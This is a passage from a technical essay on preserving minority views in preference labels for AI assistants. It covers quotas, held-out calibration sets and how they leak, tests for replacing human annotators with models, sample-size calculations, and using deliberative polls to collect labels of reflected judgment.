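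Counting positions equally gives minority positions meaningful influence, but the result depends on how the developer divides the positions. If one of two positions, "respect the family's wish", is split into a religious version and a medical one, its supporters get two thirds of the influence instead of half.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify protecting the worst off by appealing to the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should raise the lowest level of welfare among its members. The best argument for this is that a majority usually does well anyway and, as *DARC* (2026) notes, a good average score can hide persistent failures for some groups. The rule is also good at finding compromises. If both sides scored "ask the patient first" at 0.7, the rule would always select that answer, while the average would still favor telling the patient, at 0.9. The main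 objection is that the rule ignores the size of each group, so a handful of people who dislike every available answer could determine what everyone else gets.

Much of this dispute is about what the assistant should do. The labels should record what people think, so they should clearly be proportional to how many people hold each position. If a developer inflates a 10 percent position to 50 percent in the labels, anyone who uses them later will misjudge how common that position is. It is better to keep the labels proportional, record who gave them, and apply any extra weight in a separate step that others can see and change.

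### Errors and harmful views

A quota for minority labels can preserve mistakes. Suppose every annotator would tell the patient, but 5 percent click the wrong answer. A quota that reserves 10 percent of the labels for the family's side would double the influence of these errors and make them look like a minority position. A developer therefore needs evidence that some annotators actually hold a position before protecting it.

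When several people label the same item, developers often reduce their labels to a majority vote. Fang and colleagues instead keep the share of annotators who chose each answer. A standard Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between two answers' scores, so Fang and colleagues give each answer both an average score and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. They therefore add two coarse ratings of each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

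Suppose 90 percent of people call one answer acceptable and 10 percent call it good, while 60 percent call another answer acceptable and 40 percent call it good. Both answers have the same average score in this model, but the second has about five times the spread because it divides people more. In the experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supplied the coarse ratings. For value questions, people should supply these ratings, because a judge that understates disagreement would also understate the spread.

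A wide spread could still come from carelessness, which a developer can rule out only by looking at the same person's answers to several related questions. If someone who would always tell the patient makes a mistake 5 percent of the time, the chance of them siding with the family on at least five of ten such questions is about 1 in 16,000, so anyone who does is almost certainly answering deliberately. *MaxMin-RLHF* uses this kind of pattern when it sorts annotators by all of their labels together.

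Annotators' stated reasons can help explain disagreements that patterns in their labels can't. An annotator who writes "in my family we decide these things together" is expressing a value. One who thinks the law forbids doctors from telling the patient has made a factual error, which the developer can correct before asking again. One who chose answer B because it was shorter wasn't judging the issue. Written reasons take time, and people can make them up afterwards or get them from a chatbot, so it makes sense to ask for them mainly when an annotator's label differs from the majority's. Asking about a random sample of the other labels too keeps the request from signaling disapproval.

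Critics of quotas reasonably ask why training should preserve sincere positions that are harmful. A label records a view without obliging the assistant to act on it, but reward models learn from the labels, so a bigger quota for a harmful view still changes the scores. A developer can instead exclude some kinds of question from quotas, such as whether to help someone plan an assault. An explicit rule based on harm to others is much better than relying on narrowing to remove harmful views, because narrowing removes rare views whether they are harmful or not.

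The prognosis question shows how hard such a rule is to write. Some people think that hiding a prognosis seriously wrongs the patient, so they would exclude the family's side. Others think that forcing the news on a dying person is the greater harm. If the developer lets the majority decide what counts as harmful, the minority can lose its protection on the questions where it needs that protection. People who hold the minority position should therefore have a say in what the rule excludes.

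## Human-labeled calibration sets kept out of training

A developer needs a calibration set of human-labeled items, kept out of training, to check whether its quotas, label weighting and fresh human labels in each round have worked.

A developer can test a corrected predictor only on human labels that weren't used to train or correct it. In the earlier example, the predictor's figure was 5 points too low on a human-labeled sample, so the developer added 5 points. The corrected figure is now certain to match the human labels on that sample, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

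### How a calibration set leaks

The simplest leak is reusing calibration labels for training. A team short of human labels might add last year's calibration set to the training data, or merge two datasets and lose track of which items it had set aside. A flexible model can memorize those labels and match them perfectly, yet still give the family's side 4 percent on new questions.

Developers also reuse a set when they let its results decide what the model trains on. The Skywork team did this deliberately with its gold set, adding training comparisons similar to each gold comparison the reward model got wrong. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it means the gold score is no longer an independent check.

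Near-duplicates are harder to spot. For example, the calibration set may contain the prognosis question while the training data contain the same question about a dying grandmother. Suppose a predictor gives the family's side 10 percent of labels on questions it has nearly seen and 4 percent on others. If three in ten calibration items have a near-duplicate in training, the measured share is 5.8 percent instead of 4, which understates the loss by almost a third. To prevent this, a developer can group similar questions and assign each group entirely to training or to calibration. If the predictor learns individual people's views but will have to predict labels for people it hasn't seen, the developer can assign each annotator entirely to one set as well.

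A calibration set can leak even if none of its items enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 predictors that all truly match people 82 percent of the time, and picks the one that scores highest on 200 calibration labels. If the predictors' errors are independent, the winner will score about 87 percent by luck. Real predictors resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows when each score influences what the developer tries next. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that changing a model after seeing its score makes the model depend on the held-out data. He warns that the internal benchmarks companies use to test improvements can become unreliable in the same way.

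Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how misleading results can become when held-out data is reused. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and passed a small threshold in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on the held-out half, because each feature had passed the check partly by chance and combining them added up these chance correlations. Cross-validation, which repeatedly re-splits the data, wouldn't have solved the problem.

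### Reusing a set safely

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, in which an algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For predicted labels, it would work as follows:

1. The developer asks for some average, such as how often the predictor matches people, and supplies its value on the training data.
2. The algorithm calculates the same average on the held-out set and compares the two, using a threshold with some random noise added.
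3. If they are close, it returns the training value, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they aren't, it returns the held-out value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the random-data experiment, this prevented overfitting to the held-out half. The budget for failed checks can grow roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples, so doubling the set roughly quadruples the budget.

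A calibration set of a few hundred labels, though, is too small for the formal guarantee. For 100 checks, accuracy to within 5 points and 95 percent confidence, the theorem's conditions require more than 5 million held-out labels, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 labels. But it used a threshold of 4 points, which is too loose for a position that starts at 10 percent.

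The more useful lesson is to reveal as little as possible. The same paper describes a second method that gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many checks can fail, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes binary answers. A small team could use a strict version of this, in which it sees only "pass" until the first failure and then retires the set. Before that failure, the team builds the same models it would have built if every check were guaranteed to pass, so the set has no influence on them. This works only if the team sees nothing else, such as scores or lists of failed items.

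Rotation is even easier. A developer with 600 calibration labels divides them at random into three sealed sets of 200, opens one each quarter, and moves it into the training data when the quarter ends. Dwork and colleagues write that before the reusable holdout, the only known safe approach was to collect a new held-out set whenever an analysis depended on earlier results. Rotation comes close to that if the developer doesn't tune repeatedly against the open set.

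### What to measure

Average agreement is the usual score, but three other measures are more informative here. When people split 90–10 in favor of answer A, a predictor that always picks A matches more of them than one that reproduces the split.

The first is calibration within groups. When the predictor estimates that 10 percent of people would side with the family, about 10 percent should do so in each group the developer cares about. In the earlier example, 40 percent of a small group sided with the family, compared with about 8 percent of everyone else. A predictor that gives everyone 10 percent is right overall but 30 points too low for the small group. But calibration isn't enough. If half the questions split 80–20 and the rest are unanimous, a predictor that gives 90–10 for every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the questions that divide people from those that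 don't.

The developer should therefore also compare how much human and predicted labels vary on each item. A simple measure is how often two labels for the same item disagree, which is 18 percent for a 90–10 split and 2 percent for a 99–1 split. Two human labels per item are enough to estimate the average disagreement rate over many items, but identifying which items the predictor gets wrong takes more labels per item. Careless clicks also make people look more divided than they are, so retesting some annotators is useful here too.

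The most direct measure is the share of known minority positions that the predictor recovers. A developer could list 200 positions that people demonstrably hold, then count how many keep at least half their human share in the predicted labels. The developer must use separate sets of human labels to select the positions and to measure their shares. Suppose every question truly splits 90–10, and the developer selects those where at least 3 of 20 people took the minority side. In those same labels, the minority's share on the selected questions averages 18 percent. A perfect predictor would give 10 percent, so it would seem to have lost nearly half of the minority's share on average.

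### Tests for replacing an annotator

Some developers may prefer a standard test of whether a model can replace a human labeler. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works even when different people label different items, as they usually do in preference data. The test repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each. It measures how well the three agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, then replaces one of them with the model's label and measures again. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5 percent level, that the replacement increases disagreement by more than a tenth.

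The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of human judgments about text, images, audio and video, including moral judgments and preferences between answers. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass.

The test is designed to protect the judgment that annotators share. Omar and colleagues say it doesn't protect differences between them, and it can even reward a model for removing those differences. For example, if annotators split 90–10 for one answer on half the questions and 90–10 for the other answer on the rest, three human labels per question have an alpha of 0.64. Replacing one of those labels with one from a model that always gives the majority answer raises alpha to 0.75, so the model passes easily. This effect may be common, because agreement rose in 49 of the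 71 passing cases. On a dataset of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45. A more accurate annotator would also raise agreement, so a rise doesn't prove that a model has erased minority positions.

A model can also pass while ignoring a group of people, because the label it replaces comes from the entire pool, and most of the pool belongs to the larger group. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, with sizes ranging from nine and one to five and five. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when they made somewhat more errors than people. Models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated, even if they represented the smaller group's view more reliably than its own members.

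One variant of the test deals with this by running separately within each group, using only that group's labels. The researchers tried it on 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, with 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra each failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. These results show that a model can pass on the whole pool and still fail within a group, but they are weak grounds for preferring one model to another, because every failure was narrow and testing more groups makes a chance failure more likely.

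Like demographic quotas, testing by group doesn't protect a position that a few people hold in every group, because a model that always gives the majority answer can pass in all of them. A second variant, the equivalence test, is better suited to this problem. It requires that the model neither lower nor raise agreement by more than the margin, so labels that are too uniform also fail. The rise from 0.64 to 0.75 in the example above is more than twice the margin the researchers use for this variant.

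Its drawback is that it needs far more data. In simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the human annotators passed only 7 percent of the time with 100 items, 36 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 300. A failure on a small set is therefore weak evidence against a model, and even a failure on a large set shows only that the model differs from people, possibly because it makes fewer mistakes. Omar and colleagues evaluated this variant only in simulation. They also advise against using the main test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, and it may often be that low for value questions that divide people.

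### When the count hides the loss

An experiment with image generators suggests that a developer who only counts the labels for each side may also miss a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained a generator on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up a fifth of the real images. Each round used 128 training images, 72 of them fresh real ones and 56 from the previous generator. The researchers deliberately added noise to the generated images before reusing them.

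After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generator's output as bags. But typical bags, those the classifier was at least as sure about as the median real bag, had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Without noise, they kept 82 percent. The noise made the classifier count some T-shirts as bags and moved typical bags toward the edge of the category. Each round, the noise raised the bag share of the reused images by about 2 points and cut the share of typical bags by almost 4. The experiment covered only one pair of categories and concerned images, not labels, so the size of the effect doesn't transfer to value labels.

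A count could well mislead in the same way here. Labels for the family's side might stay at 10 percent overall while half of them move to questions where nobody holds that view. The equivalent of a typical bag is a label from someone who clearly holds the position, such as an annotator who sided with families on at least five of ten related questions. A developer can keep a group of such annotators in the calibration set and check whether a predictor given their earlier labels still predicts their answers.

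Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to forecast this kind of loss without running the whole loop hundreds of times. They trained many generators for a single round, on training sets with different numbers of rare images, and recorded what each produced. From this they calculated how likely each of those training sets was to come up in the next round, and repeated the calculation for six rounds to get the probability that typical bags fall below half their original share. For the setting with noise, the forecast was 34.6 percent, and 35.4 percent of actual runs ended that way. Across four image settings, the average error was about 3 points, compared with 11 for a forecast that assumed each generator copied the proportions in its training set.

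The method is much less accurate when a model's behavior changes from round to round. In a separate test on simple two-dimensional data, nine of ten types of generator had average errors below 6 points, but the tenth, which produced more and more outliers as the rounds went on, had an error of 16. The single-round results also have to come from the same pipeline that is being forecast. Using results without noise to forecast the noisy setting gave a predicted risk of 9 percent instead of 35.

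A developer could adapt the idea to labels by training predictors for one round on sets where the family's side has 10, 5 or 2 percent of the labels, then measuring that side's share of each predictor's output. This would estimate the shrink factor k at each level, whereas the simple model treated k as constant.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a developer knows that 10 percent of people side with the family and wants to find out whether that side's share of predicted labels has fallen to 5 percent. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, this takes about 180 labels, each on a different calibration item. The formula is

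n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the original share and p₁ the lower one. The earlier figure of about 430 people per collection was higher because it compared two samples of people and looked for changes in either direction.

| Fall in the position's share | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 180 |
| 10% to 8% | 1,300 |
| 3% to 1.5% | 650 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 2,000 |

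The developer needs this many labels for each kind of question or group it wants to check separately, so detecting the largest fall in the table in each of 13 non-overlapping groups would take about 2,400 labels. The figures also assume that labels are independent. If each annotator supplies ten labels, and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.1, the number needed rises from 180 to nearly 350.

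With 180 labels, a check usually detects steady narrowing within a few rounds. With a shrink factor of 0.8 and no human labels in training, the chance that a given check detects the narrowing is roughly 20 percent after one round, 50 percent after two and 75 percent after three. A year of monthly checks at the 5 percent level, each on new labels, has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5 percent for the whole year would take about 380 labels per check.

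### After an alarm

When a check fails, the developer should stop adding that predictor's labels for the affected kind of question to the training data, then repeat the check on a second sealed set. Adjusting the predictor until it passes on the first set would turn that set into a training target, and passing it would then mean very little.

If the second check also fails, the developer needs to find out whether the predictor has drifted or people have changed their minds. A small batch of fresh human labels on the same items can usually show which. If people still side with the family 10 percent of the time, the predictor has drifted. The developer can then go back to the last version that passed, discard or replace the labels that later versions produced, and give human labels more weight in the next round. If people now side with the family 5 percent of the time, the predictor may be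 right and the calibration set out of date.

An outdated predictor can also keep scoring well on a calibration set that is equally out of date. The items go out of date as well as the labels, because the answers in a three-year-old set come from models that nobody uses any more. A predictor might handle those answers well but do badly on the ones a new assistant writes. A developer can tell these problems apart by replacing a third of the set at each update and asking new people to relabel some of the old items. Changed labels on the old items suggest that people's views have shifted, while poor results only on new items suggest a problem with the predictor.

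### Whether these labels would do more good in training

A calibration set takes scarce human labels away from training. In the earlier round of 1,000 human labels and 9,000 predicted ones, holding back 200 human labels lowers the human share of the training labels from 10 to about 8 percent. With a shrink factor of 0.8, the family's side then settles at 3.1 percent of labels instead of 3.6.

Keeping these labels out of training is a loss, but a small one compared with what the developer can learn from the check. Without it, the developer wouldn't know that the position had lost almost two thirds of its share. Giving human labels more weight can then restore most of that share without any new labels. Rotation reduces the loss to a delay of a few months, because every label eventually goes into training.

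The objection is much stronger for small groups. If a developer has only 50 labels from a group and holds back 25, the check can hardly detect anything. When 10 percent of the group side with the family, 25 labels will include none for that side 7 percent of the time, so even if that view disappeared completely, the check wouldn't raise an alarm at the 5 percent level. Those labels are better used in training until the developer can recruit more members of the group.

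## Labels that stand for judgment after reflection

People can give each preference in an ordinary calibration set in a minute or two, but reflected labels take far longer to collect. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues) describes America in One Room, an experiment that brought more than 500 US voters together for a long weekend to discuss just five issues. A developer who wants many reflected labels will have to predict most of them, and will have very few human ones to check the predictions against.

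### Three things a reflected label can mean

A label for a person's judgment after reflection can stand for what they say after a set procedure, what they would say after a longer one, or what they would endorse under ideal conditions. People can directly check only predictions of the first.

A deliberative poll is a good example of a set procedure. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey records what the participants said, but it only estimates what everyone else would say after the same process. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) stresses that the "considered judgment of the public" is a hypothetical will, not the actual one. But if the sample is random, the estimate has an ordinary margin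 of error.

Predictions about what people would say after a longer procedure go beyond the data. A developer can take a few people further and see whether their answers keep changing, but then the longer procedure is just another fixed one. Sometimes extra time may add little. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), which studies judgments about whether someone has broken a rule, notes that people follow a rule's wording more closely when they have to wait before answering. It cites research suggesting that the delay only lets people suppress an initial moral response, in which case waiting even longer wouldn't change much. It isn't obvious that suppressing that response is an improvement, since on the prognosis question, sympathy for the family could be a reason and not just an impulse.

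In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues use the term "full-consideration" attitudes for those people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can supply labels for these attitudes, so the best available test of a model that claims to predict them is whether it can predict the result of a real procedure, such as a weekend of discussion. There is little reason to trust a model about ideal reflection if it fails this test. Passing is still only weak evidence, because ideal reflection might lead people to different conclusions than a weekend of discussion does.

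### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

One way to save money is to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict the remaining slow ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a joint project of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organization Ought. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, connects the work to a larger plan to train fast systems to imitate increasingly careful human judgment.

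More than 800 people gave over 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In the Fermi task, they estimated the probability that a quantity was below a given number, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They could not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they estimated the probability that a political statement was true, and could search the web. They gave a fast answer to each Fermi question after 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60 seconds, and then had another 180 seconds for a slow answer. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

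To simulate a limited budget, the researchers hid most of the slow answers from the algorithms during training. In the most severe version, 90 percent of training examples kept only the fast answer, 7 percent kept the fast and medium answers, and 3 percent kept all three. The table shows the average squared error in predicting slow answers, where lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, no extra hiding | Fermi, most severe | Politifact, no extra hiding | Politifact, most severe |
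|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on all answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Standard recommendation algorithm (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network for recommendations | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |

When no extra slow answers were hidden, the best method's error was 29 percent lower than guessing on Fermi questions and 10 percent lower on Politifact. In the most severe version, the improvements fell to 19 and 7 percent. Quick answers therefore replaced most of the slow ones with a modest loss of accuracy, but the method wasn't much more accurate than guessing to begin with.

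Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Fast and slow answers were too similar, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the wording. The regression, which did best or nearly best throughout, ignored both the wording and the person answering, so it couldn't tell one new question from another. For each slow answer in the test, the researchers usually hid the same person's fast answer. The results therefore mostly show how well other people's answers predict a person's slow answer, not how well that person's own fast answer does.

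Current language models would understand the questions far better. But these questions had right answers, so reflection tended to move people toward the same answer, which it may not do on value questions. The team also tried a more subjective task, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but volunteers didn't supply enough data.

### Tests with language models

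Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether language models can predict how people's opinions change after discussion. The three most relevant concern political and social opinions, not preferences between an assistant's answers, and their results are mostly discouraging.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated deliberation with a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming went from 57.0 percent at the start to 59.3 percent after the study materials and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. Six models simulated 498 people, based on real survey records, who read summaries of the arguments and debated in groups of six. Their initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model, and after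 the debates all six models produced majorities for halting construction.

Most of the simulated people changed their opinions for some reason other than hearing other people's arguments. When each one saw only its own earlier statements, the final figures were within 9 points of those from the debates. The simulation was also much simpler than the real event, which had experts and moderators, so some of the mismatch may come from the procedure. But the models had also got most of the starting opinions wrong.

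This study also found that all six models, when asked directly, could correctly report that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. Old polls are therefore a risky calibration set, because a model that predicts a published result may be reproducing it from its training data. A developer needs labels that record people's judgment after reflection and that are newer than the model or have never been public.

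Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five somewhat older models demographic descriptions of the participants in America in One Room and asked them the survey questions with and without balanced briefing materials. On five questions about the opposing party, real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile by 0.50 points. Three other models' simulated participants became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real ones, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. All five models gave less varied answers than people did.

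The most worrying result came from a control experiment in which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash received a briefing made up of articles on subjects like pasta and chess. Both models' simulated people became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in real people after a weekend of political discussion. So a shift in a model's answers after it reads something is not good evidence that it has predicted how reading it would affect people.

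Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real deliberative poll before relying on a model, rejecting the model if its predicted opinions shift in the wrong direction on questions about identity, and scaling the shifts down if they are too large. This is sensible, but scaling corrects only the size of a shift and can't add positions the model never predicted. They also warn that training models on simulated opinions could reinforce the stereotypes in them.

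The third study is more encouraging. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people discussing controversial topics in groups of four, then had models simulate the same groups. The standard deviation of private opinions within each group, measured on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 in groups simulated by a small Llama model. After the researchers trained that model on other groups' discussions, it fell by 0.06, much closer to the human figure. The trained model still mispredicted how individuals changed their minds, but the result suggests that a limited amount of real discussion data can correct much of a model's tendency to predict too much agreement.

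### When fewer positions are the right answer

Suppose 10 percent of people side with the family at first and 5 percent do so after reflection. A model should then predict 5 percent for the reflected label, and a prediction of 1 percent would understate how much disagreement remains. Without labels from people who have actually reflected, both predictions look plausible, so a developer can excuse almost any loss of variety by saying that people would have agreed after reflection.

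Deliberative polls show that agreement can't be safely assumed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two large online polls run with Meta, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI. Each poll had a control group that answered the survey twice without any briefing or discussion.

| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
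| Questions | 71 | 44 |
| Variance rose after deliberation | 39% of questions | 9% |
| Variance rose in the control group | 3% | 2% |
| Median change in variance, deliberation | −4.0% | −9.3% |
| Median change in variance, control | −6.8% | −5.8% |

Opinions in the control groups, which only answered the same survey twice, converged on nearly every question. The opinions of people who deliberated ended up more spread out than the control groups' in 2022 and less spread out in 2023. A developer who measured opinions only before and after a discussion, without a control group, would credit the discussion with convergence that repeating the questions can produce.

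Even real convergence can have different causes. People may be persuaded, or they may go along with the rest of the group, a risk that Luskin and colleagues call homogenization. Goyal and colleagues try to tell these apart by checking whether people change places relative to each other. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who reverse it) / all pairs

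If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the spread shrinks but people keep their order, so τ stays at 1. If people reconsider individually, some pass each other and τ falls. In the 2022 poll, the median τ was 0.25 after deliberation and 0.30 in the control group, which means about 38 percent of pairs reversed with deliberation and 35 percent without. The difference was consistent across questions, but pairs in the control group reversed almost as often without any discussion, probably because people don't answer surveys very consistently.

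When the only labels are A and B, the equivalent is to count switches in each direction. Support for the family could fall from 10 people in 100 to 5 because 5 supporters switched to the majority, or because 8 did and 3 people switched the other way. Switching in both directions is harder to explain by pressure to conform, provided there is more of it than in a control group.

### Testing the predicted spread

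A developer can separate real convergence from a model's narrowing by randomly choosing questions for human reflection and comparing the spread of the results with the predicted spread. The test would work as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from the whole pool, including ones on which the model is confident.
2. Record the model's predicted split for each question before collecting any reflected labels.
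3. Randomly assign people either to the full procedure or to a control group that just answers twice.
4. Have them give their final answers privately.
5. For each question, compare how often two people disagree after reflection with how often two draws from the predicted split would disagree.

On the prognosis question, the disagreement rate starts at 18 percent. If people split 95–5 after reflection, it falls to 9.5 percent, but under a model's prediction of a 99–1 split, it would be only 2 percent. The drop from 18 to 9.5 comes from people changing their answers, and some of that change may also occur in the control group. The further drop to 2 comes from the model's error.

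If 40 questions were all like this one, 20 reflected labels on each would estimate the average disagreement rate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, easily precise enough to distinguish 9.5 percent from 2 percent. With five questions per person, that takes 160 people, plus the control group. But people who discuss a question together influence each other. If they meet in groups of five and their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the same precision takes about 290 people. Each question should also go to several separate groups, so that one persuasive speaker doesn't determine the result.

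The developer should check which side a prediction favors as well as its spread, since a prediction of 95–5 in favor of the family has the same spread as 95–5 in favor of telling the patient.

### Combining quick, reflected and later labels

The most practical design collects labels in three layers. Many people give quick labels, a small random sample of them goes through the full procedure, and the same people answer again some months later.

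Although the quick labels don't measure reflected judgment, a developer can use them as the predictor in the correction formula described earlier, with the reflected sample supplying the correction. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 10 side with the family at first and 5 do after reflection, including 4 of the original 10. The correlation between quick and reflected labels is then about 0.53. With 10,000 quick labels, 500 reflected ones would give an estimate about as precise as nearly 700 reflected labels alone, if the labels are independent. The people who reflect must give a quick label first. They must also be a random sample, because volunteers for a weekend of discussion may change their minds differently from everyone else.

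If the procedure takes ten hours, covers five questions and pays $20 an hour, each reflected label costs $40 in wages alone. The later survey is much cheaper because it only repeats the questions, and it can show whether a change lasted after people left the group. Much of the opinion change in the AI persuasion experiments described earlier had disappeared within months, and a developer who skipped the later survey would have recorded it as considered judgment.

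*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments made immediately after using a model can give too much weight to surface qualities such as fluency and too little to consequences that people only see later, which is another reason to ask again. Someone who has nursed a dying parent since the first survey might answer the prognosis question differently. A control group should also take the later survey to show how much people's answers change with time alone.

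### When a model supplies the arguments

Developers will be tempted to have a model write the briefing materials or act as the discussion partner. The reflected labels then depend partly on the model they are supposed to check. Suppose 5 percent of people would side with the family after reading balanced materials, but the model predicts 1 percent. If the same model writes a weak version of the family's case and only 2 percent side with them afterwards, the measured error is 1 percentage point instead of 4. The next model is trained on the 2 percent figure and may write an even weaker case.

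*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers some evidence on how much the source matters. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, either about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, as a control, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average opinion shifts after the policy conversations correlated positively with the shifts in the polls, so the models weren't simply pushing people in arbitrary directions.

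The standard deviation of opinions, however, had fallen by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but rose by about 0.1 after conversations with the models, although this rise wasn't statistically significant relative to the control group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but didn't test this. For reflected labels, this means a chatbot may reproduce the average effect of a discussion without reproducing how divided people are afterwards.

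Using another company's model for the briefing may not help much, since the six models had very similar effects. It is better for people who hold each position to write or approve the case for it. A model can still help find arguments that nobody has thought of, which Jang and colleagues consider a more promising role than simulating the public. The developer can also give some people, chosen at random, materials written without a model. If support for the family is 5 percent among them and 2 percent among those who read the model's materials, the difference is due to the materials.

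### Whether any procedure is neutral

Critics can object that choosing a method of reflection already favors some answers. Hewitt and colleagues partly agree, since experts have to decide what goes into the briefing and can't do so from a "view from nowhere." Deliberative polling also comes from Western liberal democratic traditions, and people from communitarian or Confucian ones may not share its assumptions.

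This objection is strong on the prognosis question. People disagree about whether the decision belongs to the patient or the family. A procedure in which each person talks to strangers and then answers alone already treats moral judgment as an individual matter. Someone who thinks families should decide such things together might say that people should reflect by talking to their own relatives. Discussion also favors positions that are easy to argue for over ones that rest on faith or custom.

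People dispute the procedure itself here, which undermines the usual reply that they can accept a procedure as fair without agreeing on the answer, as they do with elections. Developers can't avoid the problem by skipping reflection, because quick labels favor whatever comes to mind first. This second reply shows that every method has a bias, but not that any particular method is acceptable.

The most convincing reply is to use more than one procedure and see which results depend on the procedure chosen. If 5 percent of people side with the family after talking to strangers and 15 percent do after talking to relatives, neither figure is simply what people think on reflection. The developer should store both, along with the quick labels and a record of how people reached each judgment. A position that people keep after one kind of reflection but not another is still one that people hold, and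 averaging the two results or keeping only the more convenient one would hide that.

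## What protection costs

Most of the safeguards described so far take people's time, and a developer may reasonably doubt that the time is worth paying for. A language model can sometimes estimate a group's views more accurately than a survey of a few of its members can.

### Where a model beats a few people

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for predicted labels in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They used 120 online comments, each labeled toxic or not by at least 50 people from a particular group, such as women. They asked models to estimate what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the real percentages. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

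This is possible because a few labels are a noisy sample. If a share p of the group would call a comment toxic, the average of n labels has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The average is unbiased, but when n is small it depends heavily on who happens to answer. A model gives nearly the same estimate every time, so its error is almost all bias, and it does better on average than n labels whenever its squared bias is below p(1 − p)/n. Labels from more people reduce the error of the average, but running the model again hardly helps because it repeats the same bias.

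The models also predicted a group's views better than people did, even people who belonged to the group. So a developer who can't reach a group is usually better off asking a model than asking other annotators to guess the group's views.

Letting a model reason first can make its estimate worse. In tests on non-binary people's judgments, switching on reasoning made four models' estimates less accurate. Amin and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the models tended to stop estimating how many people would object and start deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. On the prognosis question, a model might similarly conclude that the patient has a right to know, then report that almost everyone agrees.

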